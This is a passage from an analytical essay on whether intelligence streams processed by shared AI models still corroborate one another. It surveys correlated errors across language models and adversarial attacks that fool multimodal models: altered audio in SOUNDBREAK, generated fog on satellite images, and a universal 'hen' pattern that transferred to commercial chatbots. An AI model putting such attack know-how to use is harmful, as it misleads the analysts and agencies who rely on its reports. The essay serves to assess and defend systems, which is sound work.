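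The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal numbers. For false visual details, most of the probes could tell a misleading question from a normal one about 83% to 86% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from the wording, since a classifier given only the text reached 73%. The evidence for audio was weaker. Using the probes' signal to help choose answers raised the models' average score from 38% to 53%, with normal and misleading questions weighted equally.

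Two stronger models failed differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 94% of the false visual details and 49% of the false audio ones, but it answered only about half of the normal questions correctly, partly because it also rejected true details. Qwen3-Omni showed the same tendency. In an agency, a model like that would raise so many alarms that analysts might stop checking them.

Extra streams sometimes made models worse at detecting false details. Without the video, Qwen3-Omni caught 14 percentage points more of the false audio details. Three other models caught 5 to 6 points more of the false visual details without the sound, while MiniCPM-o did better with both streams. These tests put a false claim in the question rather than tampering with a sensor, but analysts' questions often contain assumptions. If an analyst mistakes launchers at the quarry for drilling rigs and asks when the rigs arrived,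 a model that accepts the premise could supply a date without correcting the mistake.

*When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) found a similar gap in models that handle sound and text. The models stayed highly confident when they followed text that contradicted the audio, although their internal numbers suggested they had detected the conflict. *C³PO* (2026) found that leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, performed well below people when video, sound, images and text disagreed, and that the performance of smaller open models often collapsed.

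Training helps if it covers every kind of conflict. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a model that should have relied on sound did so in 43% of cases where the picture conflicted with it. Training on all the combinations of matching and conflicting picture and sound raised this to 61%, but training on conflicts in one direction raised it only to 45%. An agency can't easily collect genuine examples of its opponents' forgeries, so it would have to create the conflicting examples itself.

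Tests that use invented conflicts may also be too easy. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaces one, two or all three of a video's picture, sound and text with material from other subjects. It chooses each replacement independently, so two false inputs usually disagree with each other as well as with the genuine one, whereas an opponent who controlled two streams would make them agree.

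### Changes to the sound alone

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attacked newer models that process sound, video and text together, a design closer to form A. They altered only the sound and left the video and the question unchanged. With full access to the model, they built a single alteration that they could add to many recordings. They aimed to make the model give any wrong answer, not a particular one.

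The main target was VideoLLAMA2, an open model. On a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, an attack on the audio encoder alone turned 89% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. An attack that combined six methods did this to 96% of them, cutting accuracy from 96% to 4%. Some questions presumably depend on sound, so a ruined soundtrack should lower accuracy somewhat. But 4% is far below what guessing among a few options would achieve, so the altered audio was steering the model away from correct answers that the unaltered video could often have supported.

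The model's confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85 under the combined attack, so an analyst relying on it would have had little warning.

The attack was much weaker outside the conditions the researchers built it for. The same alteration spoiled 59% of the answers in a set of video descriptions and 14% in a set of questions about musical performances. Transfer between models was even lower, with an alteration built on VideoLLAMA2 spoiling 4.6% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers and 3.6% of Qwen3-Omni's. But Hussain and colleagues used a method for that comparison that spoiled only 10% of VideoLLAMA2's own answers, so the test is weak evidence about whether their strongest attacks would transfer.

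The comparison of audio encoders is more informative. The strong encoder attack reduced the similarity between the embeddings of clean and altered sound to 0.50 in VideoLLAMA2's own encoder, 0.75 and 0.70 in the two Qwen models, and 0.62 in PANN, a separate network for recognising sounds. The attack disturbed the other encoders less, but it still affected them. Transfer between different audio encoders looks weaker than transfer between relatives of CLIP, which would help an agency that used different models for different streams.

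Hussain and colleagues ran all the attacks digitally, without playing the altered sound through a loudspeaker or sending it over a telephone network, and they tested no defences.

### Inside the backbone or on the raw data

A check inside the backbone uses only what the encoders produce. If an altered picture of launchers has exactly the same embedding as a genuine picture of drilling rigs, no comparison of embeddings can separate them. A check on the raw data uses *x* + δ itself, where the alteration is still present and a person can still see the launchers. Checks on a model's intermediate layers use more information than the final embedding contains, but they still depend on the attacked model.

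A check of the raw audio might catch attacks like those in *SOUNDBREAK*. Hussain and colleagues describe their encoder attack as having low perceptual distortion, based on a software comparison of spectrograms. But they measured a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.77 decibels, so the distortion carried about 1.5 times as much energy as the original sound. In the combined attack, it carried about four times as much. They used no human listeners, but a linguist who played such a recording would very probably hear that something was wrong, and a simple measurement of the sound could flag it too.

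A separate speech recogniser, Whisper, did not resist the louder attacks. The encoder attack succeeded on more than 97% of its test recordings. Hussain and colleagues found that Whisper responded mainly to the amount of distortion, and its transcripts contained many more errors. Two models can therefore fail on the same recording, but an analyst who saw a garbled transcript beside a confident answer from the shared model would at least have a reason to listen to the recording.

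Checking raw data can reveal that someone altered a file, but it can miss a staged call or an inflatable launcher because the recording or photograph is itself genuine.

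## Do models from different suppliers fail independently?

If one shared model can make several reports wrong together, the obvious remedy is to give each discipline a model from a different supplier. In the quarry case, one company's model would label the photograph, another's would transcribe the call, and a third's would summarise the posts. Whether this makes the reports independent again depends on how often separately built models go wrong at the same time.

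In published experiments, different models fail together less often than repeated runs of the same model, but much more often than they would if their errors were independent. Some attacks also work on models from several suppliers. Almost all of these experiments gave every model the same input, whereas intelligence disciplines work from different inputs, so the results probably overstate the problem for an agency.

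### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers proposed a similar remedy, N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978. Separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification, and a voter compares the results. With three versions, two correct results should outvote a wrong one. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

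In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 independently written versions of one program failed independently. According to Ganssle, who edits the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*, they ran a million tests on each version, and a surprising number of versions failed in the same way on the same input. Joint failures were frequent enough for Knight and Leveson to reject the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

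The programmers worked separately but on the same problem. Some inputs are probably hard for anyone to handle correctly, and if one programmer misreads a passage, another is likely to misread it too.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the particular problem they had set, but supporters of N-version programming still criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained of inaccurate statements about their work. They had tested only whether the programs' failures were statistically independent. Three programs with overlapping failures may well be better than one, but the result means that an engineer cannot simply multiply their failure rates. An analyst who multiplies the likelihood ratios of three reports makes the same assumption of independence.

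Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. An intelligence agency can tolerate much higher error rates, so testing its streams jointly is at least possible.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 language models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options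 per question, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a much larger effect on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. An agency that bought the best model from each of three suppliers could therefore end up with three models that make unusually similar mistakes.

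Models from different suppliers can also be closely related. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. They also found 97% agreement between a Meta model that handles pictures and text and a related model that handles only text. If the imagery office used the first and the open-source desk used the second, they could have many of the same gaps in knowledge, though this is an inference because the test used text questions for both.

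Using a second model to check the first has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

Some of this agreement must come from the questions. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so two unrelated students would often choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and corrected for this effect by using the other models' responses to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. After the correction, agreement between pairs of models still averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the most agreement possible.

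They also tried to predict which pairs would fail together. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's response helped a compression program shorten another's:

NCD(*x*, *y*) = [C(*xy*) − min(C(*x*), C(*y*))] / max(C(*x*), C(*y*)),

where C is the length of a text after compression and *xy* is the two texts joined together. A low value means that the responses have many patterns in common. They then removed the part of the measure that reflected only which characters the models used, and not their order. Pairs that differed more on the corrected measure made fewer of the same errors on the separate test questions, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship had the same direction on all ten sets.

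A correlation of that size explains only about 5% of the remaining variation. The excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs erred together more than chance would explain. An agency could use such a measure to choose between candidate models, but it would be poor evidence that two models were independent.

### What a different model adds

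*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared models' errors on a hard multiple-choice exam. Repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. Six different models of similar accuracy had an average correlation of 0.42. Changing the supplier mattered much less than changing the model. In a wider group of 15 models from nine suppliers, the correlation on the same exam was 0.40 between models from the same supplier and 0.38 between models from different suppliers.

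As a rough illustration, suppose that two streams in the quarry case have errors with these correlations. Each raises a false alarm at 5% of empty sites, so the chance that both do is

0.05² + *r* × 0.05 × 0.95,

where *r* is the correlation. The chance that both detect a real battery is 0.9² + *r* × 0.9 × 0.1. Starting from a 10% chance of a battery, the results are as follows.

| Second report comes from | Error correlation | Confidence if both are positive |
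|---|---|---|
| No second report | n/a | 67% |
| The same model, asked again | 0.80 | 71% |
| A different model of similar accuracy | 0.42 | 81% |
| A fully independent stream | 0 | 97% |

Asking a different model is clearly better than asking the same one again, but it adds slightly less than half the confidence that an independent report would. The correlations behind this estimate come from models that answered identical exam questions, so a second stream that observes the quarry in a different way should add more.

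### Forecasting errors

Correlations can also exaggerate how much models have in common. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concluded that the three models work like one forecaster with some noise added.

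The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. When two models forecast the same event, the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts, and that alone makes their errors correlate. Two forecasters who picked every probability at random between 0% and 100% would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the events happened. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier research calculated errors the same way.

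All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common fault. A shared bias like this could affect several intelligence streams even if each model saw different evidence. These are older models, and newer ones may be less biased or biased in another direction.

### All models wrong at once

Each stream's error rate and the pairwise correlations between streams are enough to calculate how often two streams fail together, but not how often three or more all fail together. Suppose an agency tests three streams on 1,000 empty sites. Each stream raises 50 false alarms, and each pair raises a false alarm together at 20 sites. The table shows two ways this could happen.

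| Number of sites with a false alarm | Joint errors fall on the same sites | Joint errors fall on different sites |
|---|---|---|
| From exactly one stream | 90 | 30 |
| From exactly two streams | 0 | 60 |
| From all three streams | 20 | 0 |
| From any given stream | 50 | 50 |
| From any given pair together | 20 | 20 |

The two columns match in the last two rows, so every pairwise correlation is the same. But all three streams wrongly agree at 2% of sites in one column and never do in the other. An agency that checked its models only in pairs could not tell the two cases apart, although the common-mode probability *c* would be 2% in one and too low to show up in the other.

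Chen tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on 330 mathematics problems that called for a written answer. A standard statistical model fitted to the record of every pair predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of the problems. They did so on 5.2%.

The likely reason is that some problems are too hard for every model. If a problem defeats all the models with probability π, and each otherwise fails separately with probability *a*, then *m* models all fail with probability

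π + (1 − π) × *a*^*m*.

The quarry calculation has the same form, with *c* in place of π. Adding models shrinks only the last term, so the joint rate never falls below π. The standard statistical model instead predicts a joint rate that falls towards zero as the group grows. In Chen's data, the standard model's predictions were accurate for two models and became steadily worse as the group grew to 67.

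For an agency with three streams, the gap between the predicted and actual joint failure rates would therefore be smaller than it was for 67 models, but the joint failure rate itself would probably be higher. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, so any three of them failed together on at least that share of this test.

The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems that all the models failed. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but lies entirely above the prediction. A mistake in the answer key would look like a joint failure, so a few wrong answers in the key could account for part of the gap. However, Chen found a similar excess on a harder set of mathematics problems, where all the models failed on 13 of 298, and on programming tasks, where all 18 models failed on 5 of 63.

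Models can all be wrong without agreeing. If 67 models got a mathematics problem wrong, they could give many different numbers, and anyone comparing the answers would notice the disagreement. Whether there is a battery in the quarry is a yes-or-no question, so if all three streams get it wrong, they give the same answer, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Question format also mattered. On multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, 52 models never all failed the same question, even though some were weak. With so many models choosing from a short list, at least one is likely to pick the right option. When Chen removed the options and had a panel of five language models grade the written answers, all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions. A vehicle detector chooses from a few labels, as in the multiple-choice test, while a captioning model writes its own answer, so agencies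 may see more joint failures as they move from detectors to general models that describe what they find.

### A certificate from one test

Chen uses β, the rate at which all the models fail together, as a simple test for anyone thinking of combining them. If every model answers a question wrongly, a vote among them or a program that picks the best model for each question must also be wrong. The accuracy of any such combination therefore cannot exceed 1 − β.

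To apply the test, a buyer gives all the models the same questions with known answers, counts the joint failures, and calculates a lower confidence limit for β. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives a ceiling on the accuracy of any vote among the models, which Chen calls a certificate. On the mathematics problems, the lower limit was 3.0%, so the ceiling was 97%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so no vote could improve on it by more than about 13 points. In practice, combining models often brings no improvement over the best single model. On the hard multiple-choice exam, majority votes among three of the 15 models scored on average 10 points below the best of the three, mainly because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

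An agency interested in corroboration would need the upper confidence limit instead, because it wants to know how high the common-mode probability could be. A test without joint failures does not show that this probability is negligible. In Chen's science test, the upper limit was still about 3% after 130 questions with no joint failure. Similarly, if an agency tested its three streams on 130 empty sites without a unanimous false alarm, *c* could still be as high as 3%. At that value, by the 1/*c* limit described earlier, agreement among the streams could raise a 10% chance of a battery to no more than about 79%.

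### Attacks that carry over

An opponent can look for errors that separate models have in common. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for satellite images with FogFool, a method that generates a natural-looking fog pattern and adjusts it in 20 steps until a classifier mislabels the scene. Most classifiers kept over 90% of their normal accuracy under ordinary simulated fog of the same density, so the damage came mainly from the pattern.

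The researchers used three classifiers to create the fog, then tested it on five others with different designs. On average, it fooled these five 84% of the time on RESISC images and 52% on UC Merced images, the two collections used in the backdoor tests described earlier. An older method that altered pixels directly fooled them 76% and 51% of the time, so the weakness is not limited to fog.

These classifiers had more in common than models from five suppliers would. Zhuang and colleagues trained all eight themselves on the same images, and some of the five were larger versions of the three used to build the attack. The attack's success rates do not show how often all five failed on the same picture, and on RESISC that share could be anywhere from roughly 19% to 75%.

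Classifiers fooled by fog often gave different wrong answers. On the UC Merced dataset, one model design tended to mistake foggy scenes for golf courses and another for rivers. An analyst who compared the two would see that something was wrong, even without knowing the right answer. But every model tended to mistake scrubland for forest. An attack meant only to cause errors can still make models agree when one wrong answer is the natural mistake.

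Attacks that steer models toward a chosen wrong answer are more dangerous for corroboration. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a single pattern that makes models misidentify many different pictures as, for example, a hen. They used one public CLIP model and public images, and had no access to the models under attack. Huang and colleagues' universal pattern, described earlier, needed a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders to reach its best results.

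The method moves a picture's embedding towards the word "hen" and away from the words for other objects. At each step it also rotates, shifts, resizes and partly covers the picture, so that the pattern does not depend on quirks of the one CLIP model. Without these changes, the success rate against four types of classifier trained on ordinary photographs fell from 63–85% to 0.4–12%.

The attack also worked across architectures. It was built on a transformer version of CLIP but fooled ResNet classifiers 77% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier test, attacks built on a transformer CLIP almost never worked on a ResNet model. The new attack could change each pixel twice as much, which explains some of the difference, but an agency should not count on a different architecture for protection.

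Xu and colleagues then sent 100 altered pictures to commercial services, limiting the pixel changes to the more usual 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if the service named the hen, with or without the real object.

| Service | Named the hen | Named only the hen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 16% |

If all three models received the same 100 pictures, as the description suggests, at least 34 pictures must have fooled both Claude and GPT-4o, which come from different companies. By the stricter measure, the two may never have failed on the same picture. GPT-4o also described the hen as an unnatural layer over the picture in 24% of cases, so a second model sometimes revealed the attack instead of repeating the error. All three models are now old, but Fu and colleagues' success against GPT-5-mini suggests that this kind of transfer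 still works.

Thirteen models trained to resist attacks gave the attacker's answer 15% to 30% of the time when tested on very small pictures, compared with more than 90% for most ordinary models.

### Different evidence about one event

None of these studies tested different models on different evidence about the same event, which is how the disciplines use them. Knight and Leveson gave all 27 programs the same inputs. The language models answered the same questions, and the image classifiers classified the same pictures. Much of their joint failure probably comes from inputs that are hard for any program or model. At the quarry, haze and a bad telephone line each affect only one stream, so the errors they cause should be close to independent, whoever supplied the models.

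Common gaps in knowledge, such as when a model associates the new launcher with mining equipment, are more likely to remain after a change of suppliers. Suppliers collect much of their training data from the same public internet, so three companies' models could all have the same gap.

Different models should help more against an opponent who attacks every stream. He needs a separate attack for each stream either way, but with unrelated models he can no longer develop all the attacks on a single model. In the earlier calculation, where each attack worked 70% of the time, all three streams missed 9.8% of hidden batteries. If unfamiliar models cut each attack's success rate to 30%, that figure would fall to about 1.3%. The effect is large because the opponent has to succeed in all three streams. The 30% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the success rate for intercepted calls.

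An experiment could separate the effect of different evidence from the effect of different models. Researchers would need events recorded in pictures, sound and text, where the truth about each event is known. They would run one shared model on all three kinds of evidence, then use a model from a different supplier for each kind, and count how often all three results were wrong. If the shared model failed on all three no more often than the separate models did, using different suppliers would give little protection against ordinary errors. If the separate models still failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent, the cause would have to be what their developers had taught them about the subject.

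## What would restore independent checks, and at what cost?

An agency that runs all its streams through one model can try to make that model fail less often or stop using it for one of the streams. The quarry figures allow a rough comparison. With three streams on one model and *c* at 2%, three reports of a battery raise its estimated probability from 10% to about 80%, whereas independent reports would raise it to 99.8%.

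Suppose engineers harden the model until *c* falls tenfold, to 0.2%. The likelihood ratio of three positive reports becomes

(0.998 × 0.9³) / (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.05³) ≈ 342,

which turns odds of 1:9 into 38:1, or about 97%.

Now suppose the agency leaves *c* at 2% but moves the intercepted call to a model whose errors have nothing to do with the shared one's. The two streams that still share a model have a combined ratio of

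(0.98 × 0.9²) / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05²) ≈ 35.4.

The separate stream multiplies that by 18, giving about 636. The odds become 71:1, and confidence rises to 98.6%.

Moving one stream works so well because a shared flaw can then produce only two false reports. The third stream must err on its own, which happens in one case in 20, so the move reduces false alarms about as much as cutting *c* twentyfold. A stream misses a real battery one time in ten, so against concealment the move gives only a tenfold gain, the same as the hardening.

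| What the agency does | Confidence after three positive reports | Chance that all three miss a real battery |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps three streams on one model, *c* = 2% | 79.8% | 2.1% |
| Hardens the model until *c* = 0.2% | 97.4% | 0.3% |
| Moves one stream to a fully independent model | 98.6% | 0.3% |
| Moves one stream to a weaker independent model (80% detection, 10% false alarms) | 96.9% | 0.6% |
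| Does both, with an equally good separate model | 99.7% | 0.1% |

The remedies would also change the report's wording. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties verbal estimates to ranges of probability. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. An analyst who thought the three reports were independent would call the battery "almost certain", although the evidence justified only "likely" because of the shared flaw. Either remedy would make "almost certain" correct if it worked as well as the table assumes.

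### How separate a separate model is

Full independence is the optimistic assumption, since even models from different suppliers can have the same gaps. If a fraction *f* of the shared model's flaws also misleads the separate model, the chance of three false reports becomes

0.02*f* + 0.02 × (1 − *f*) × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.05³.

With *f* at 5%, confidence is about 97%, no better than after the tenfold hardening. It falls to 93% with *f* at 25% and to 88% with *f* at 50%. *f* is probably small for an attack tailored to one image encoder and larger for a launcher missing from every model's training data, but no experiment described so far has measured it.

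The separate model can be weaker than the best one available. In the table, a model with twice the best model's false-alarm and miss rates still brings confidence to 97%. One that detects only 60% of batteries and has a 15% false-alarm rate brings it to 94%. An agency that always buys the highest-scoring model for each job will therefore tend to give up corroboration for a gain in accuracy that is worth less.

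An independent stream is also useful when it disagrees. If the photograph and the posts both indicate a battery but the separately processed call does not, confidence falls from about 80% to 29%, which is a good reason to look at the quarry again.

Most of the cost is probably in data and upkeep. A second model needs its own labels, which are expensive, as NGA's Sequoia programme shows. Someone also has to test and update the model for as long as the agency uses it. Official policy tends to favour consolidation instead. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive that governs AI in US intelligence agencies, tells the community's chief AI officer to consolidate AI efforts with the Defense Department where practical. It also asks for as much interoperability as possible with outside partners, including allies. These are sensible ways to save money, but they make it more likely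 that models will share a common ancestor.

### The limits of one archive

A cheaper idea is to train several models on the data the agency already has and hope that they fail on different inputs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) works out mathematically how far this can go. In its setup, a learner receives one set of training examples and must produce several models that are each accurate and that rarely all misclassify the same input. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and it covers only yes-or-no classification with correct labels and no attacker.

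The benchmark is a learner that trains each model on its own fresh data. If one training run misclassifies a given input with probability *q*, then *t* models trained on *t* separate sets all misclassify it with probability *q*^*t*. Whether models trained on a single set can come close to this rate depends on where the errors come from.

Sometimes the training data happen to lack what a model needs. If launchers of a new type appear in a share *p* of all relevant pictures, an archive of *N* pictures contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and every model trained on that archive may then miss the launcher. The probability is about 37% when *N* is 1/*p*. Reducing it to 2% takes about 3.9/*p* pictures, and reducing it to 0.2% takes about 6.2/*p*.

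Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the worst case, pushing the joint failure rate on an input down to γ requires multiplying the usual amount of training data by a factor that grows with log(1/γ). Training more models on the same data doesn't remove the requirement, because learning "cannot, in general, manufacture independence from missing information". The logarithmic growth is fairly good news, since cutting the rate from 2% to 0.2% takes only about 1.6 times as much data. But that assumes the launcher appears in pictures the agency can collect. If nobody has photographed that type of launcher, *p* is zero and a bigger archive doesn't help.

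The other source of error is chance within the training itself, such as the random starting point. Here, training again on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues use a property called pointwise replicability. A training method has it if, with the random choices held fixed, it nearly always gives the same answer about an input when trained on different samples. If the answers differ with probability at most ρ, and *q* is below one half, then *k* runs with fresh random choices all misclassify the input with probability at most

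(2*q* + √ρ)^*k*,

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible training sets. With *q* at 5%, ρ at 1% and three runs, the bound is 0.8%. Three models with truly independent errors would all fail about 0.01% of the time. The guarantee also excludes inputs that a single run usually gets wrong, and the new launcher could well be one of those.

Replicable training needs a lot of data, with the amount growing at least in proportion to about 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore advise dividing the data among the models unless replicability is needed for another reason. Under their assumptions, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against joint error than one model trained on everything and used twice. The bound on joint error falls from the order of (*d*/*n*) × log(*n*/*d*) to the order of *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples in each half and *d* measures how complex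 the models can be.

Two intelligence offices could apply this by each training a model on a different half of a shared archive. Each model would probably be somewhat worse, but an all-source analyst would get two reports that corroborate each other better. The guarantee no longer applies if the labels contain mistakes, and Cohen and colleagues note that shared label noise can itself make models fail together. That may help explain the celebrity-photograph experiment, where models trained from scratch on one collection had the most errors in common.

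An appendix deals with form C, where offices retrain copies of one backbone. If *q*_B is the error rate of a model built on backbone B, then averaging over the backbones that the offices might have started from gives

average of (*q*_B)^*k* ≥ (average of *q*_B)^*k*.

The left side is the joint failure rate with one shared backbone, and the right side is the rate with separate backbones. Suppose 2% of possible backbones cause every copy to miss the launcher, and copies of the rest each miss it 10% of the time. Three offices sharing one backbone would then all miss it 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.16% if each had its own. The 2.1% figure matches the earlier quarry result for concealment.

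Cohen and colleagues conclude that rerunning only the fine-tuning generally cannot repair a blind spot in a shared backbone, although fine-tuning on new pictures of the launcher might. They discuss backbones only briefly and name them as a direction for future work.

### Diverse shutdown equipment

Nuclear regulators decided that some functions need a second path of a different kind. A reactor's trip system inserts the control rods that stop the chain reaction, but its duplicate channels can share a defect. In 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule for cases in which a plant needs to shut down and the trip system fails. The rule required pressurised-water reactors to have separate equipment that starts the emergency feedwater and stops the turbine. That equipment had to be diverse from the trip system, from the sensor's output to the device that finally acts. Some reactor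 designs also needed a second, diverse way of inserting the rods.

The rule allowed the backup to use the same kind of sensor as long as everything after the sensor's output was different. Intelligence streams on a shared backbone instead have different sensors and common processing. An equivalent rule would require at least one stream to have separate processing from the sensor's output to the finished report, including any software that drafts the text.

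The NRC extended the idea to computerised controls in 1993. Applicants had to assume that a software fault could disable several channels at once and analyse whether the plant would cope. If the fault could disable a safety function, they had to provide a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one that would protect the plant. The backup could be lower grade than the main system if it was good enough for the job. This is consistent with the quarry calculation, in which a mediocre independent stream recovers most of the lost confidence.

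Operators have to maintain and test a diverse backup for decades, and equipment that can stop a turbine in an emergency can also stop it by mistake. In 2023 the Commission loosened its digital policy to let operators use risk analysis to justify alternatives to a diverse backup. Intelligence agencies would have a harder time making such a case, because a plant's risk analysis deals largely with equipment faults, while agencies face opponents who look for weaknesses the analysis missed.

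### Processing without a neural encoder

The check that differs most from a shared AI model may be one that uses no neural network. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an Australian explainer on multi-agent AI systems, recommends checks that use another method, such as human review or fixed rules. It also recommends treating unanimous agreement about a new or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign.

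The radar at the quarry suits this approach. Conventional software can measure the frequency of its pulses, their length and the interval between them, and compare these with a library of known radars. Physics limits how freely the opponent can change the pattern. A radar measures distance by timing echoes, so the longest distance it can measure without confusing one pulse's echo with the next is

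(speed of light × interval between pulses) / 2.

With one millisecond between pulses, a radar can measure range unambiguously out to 150 kilometres. An opponent who shortens the interval to disguise the radar also shortens that range, unless he compensates with more complicated pulse patterns. The waveforms that Gazit and colleagues designed against spectrogram detectors would have no detector network to exploit, although the added signal might still spoil the measurements.

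Fixed rules usually handle noise, overlapping signals and radars that vary their pulses less well than a trained network does. Suppose the conventional path detects 60% of batteries and has a 15% false alarm rate. If the agency adds it as a fourth stream beside three that share a model, confidence when all four report a battery is 94%, compared with 80% when the original three agree. The chance that every stream misses a real battery falls from 2.1% to about 0.8%. The conventional path would also report a radar missing from its library as unknown, which is more useful than a confident wrong label.

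People can supply an independent path for the other streams by returning to the raw material. Whether they have time depends on whether the agency is more worried about false reports or missed batteries. If 100 of 1,000 sites have batteries and *c* is 2%, all three streams would report a battery at about 90 sites, and around 18 of those reports would be false. Analysts could plausibly examine the original photographs and recordings for 90 sites. All three streams would report nothing at about 758 sites, roughly two of which would have a hidden battery. To find those two, analysts would have to go through nearly everything that the software was bought to sort.

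Checking a sample of the all-clears would be affordable, but the sample would seldom include one of the two. The agency would do better to concentrate its checks on sites where concealment would matter most. Human checking may also be declining. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

### What hardening can and cannot do

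A tenfold cut in *c* is more than public experiments support. The hardened models in Xu and colleagues' tests gave the attacker's answer roughly a third to a sixth as often as most ordinary ones. If every shared failure came from attacks like these, and hardening reduced them in the same proportion, *c* would fall from 2% to between 0.3% and 0.7%, and confidence after three positive reports would be 92% to 96%. Those tests used very small images, so the improvement on satellite images could be larger or smaller.

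Hardening also affects only part of *c*. It trains a model to ignore small deliberate changes to its inputs, but it adds no examples of launchers missing from the training data and does not help the model detect a staged telephone call.

The loss of accuracy is easy to underestimate. The gentler hardened encoder in Mei and colleagues' tests cost 11% of captioning quality. If each stream in the quarry case lost 11% of its detections, the detection rate would fall from 90% to 80%. Even with *c* at 0.2%, the chance that all three streams missed a real battery would be

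0.002 + 0.998 × 0.2³ ≈ 1.0%.

Hardening would then only halve the misses, compared with the sevenfold cut in the table. Confidence after three positive reports would barely fall, to 96%, but the streams would agree on a real battery only about half the time, down from 71%. These figures are illustrative, because a captioning score is not a detection rate. They do show a disadvantage of repairing a shared model: the repair can make every stream worse, whereas moving one stream to a weaker model affects only that stream.

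An agency can reduce the loss by hardening only the streams that an opponent can easily tamper with. Pictures from social media are probably the first to harden. The agency can do this in forms B and C by hardening one encoder without changing the others, but it may not be able to in form A, where a single model processes everything.

### Attacking every stream at once

An agency needs to run the joint tests described earlier before it can trust either remedy. To be 95% sure that hardening had brought *c* for ordinary false alarms below 0.2%, it would need to test about 1,500 empty sites and get no unanimous false alarms.

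Testing with deliberate attacks takes far fewer cases than testing for accidental failures, because attacks succeed much more often than accidents happen. If testers tried 29 times to mislead all three streams about the same event and failed every time, the agency could be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than 10% of the time. That result applies only to attacks of the kind and quality the testers used.

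The common-mode probability under attack would then be, roughly,

share of events that the opponent attacks × joint success rate.

If the opponent attacked one hidden battery in four and succeeded 10% of the time, *c* for misses would be about 2.5%. A test can estimate only the success rate. Analysts have to judge how often he would attack, as they judge his other intentions.

The agency could stage the events itself by parking its own launchers on a training range, photographing them from a satellite, and having staff make a suitable telephone call and put posts on a private channel. Testers would try to make every stream report the launchers as drilling rigs. Because the agency knows the truth, it could tell after each trial whether all the streams failed together. Running the same events through one shared model and then through separate ones would also give a first estimate of *f*.

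Official rules allow such tests but don't clearly call for them. A section of the US Code, *Additional responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for artificial intelligence policies*, requires policies on when agencies should test models for vulnerabilities to deliberate interference. ODNI's AI directive requires each agency to keep testing its AI for unexpected changes in performance. An agency could satisfy both by testing one model at a time, but that kind of testing failed to detect the growing shared weakness in the handwritten-digit experiment.

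The directive also forbids staff from using malicious techniques against an agency's AI unless that agency's chief AI officer has approved it in advance. A test that covered imagery, signals and open-source systems would probably need approval from several officers. The results would be sensitive because they would show which attacks work on classified systems.

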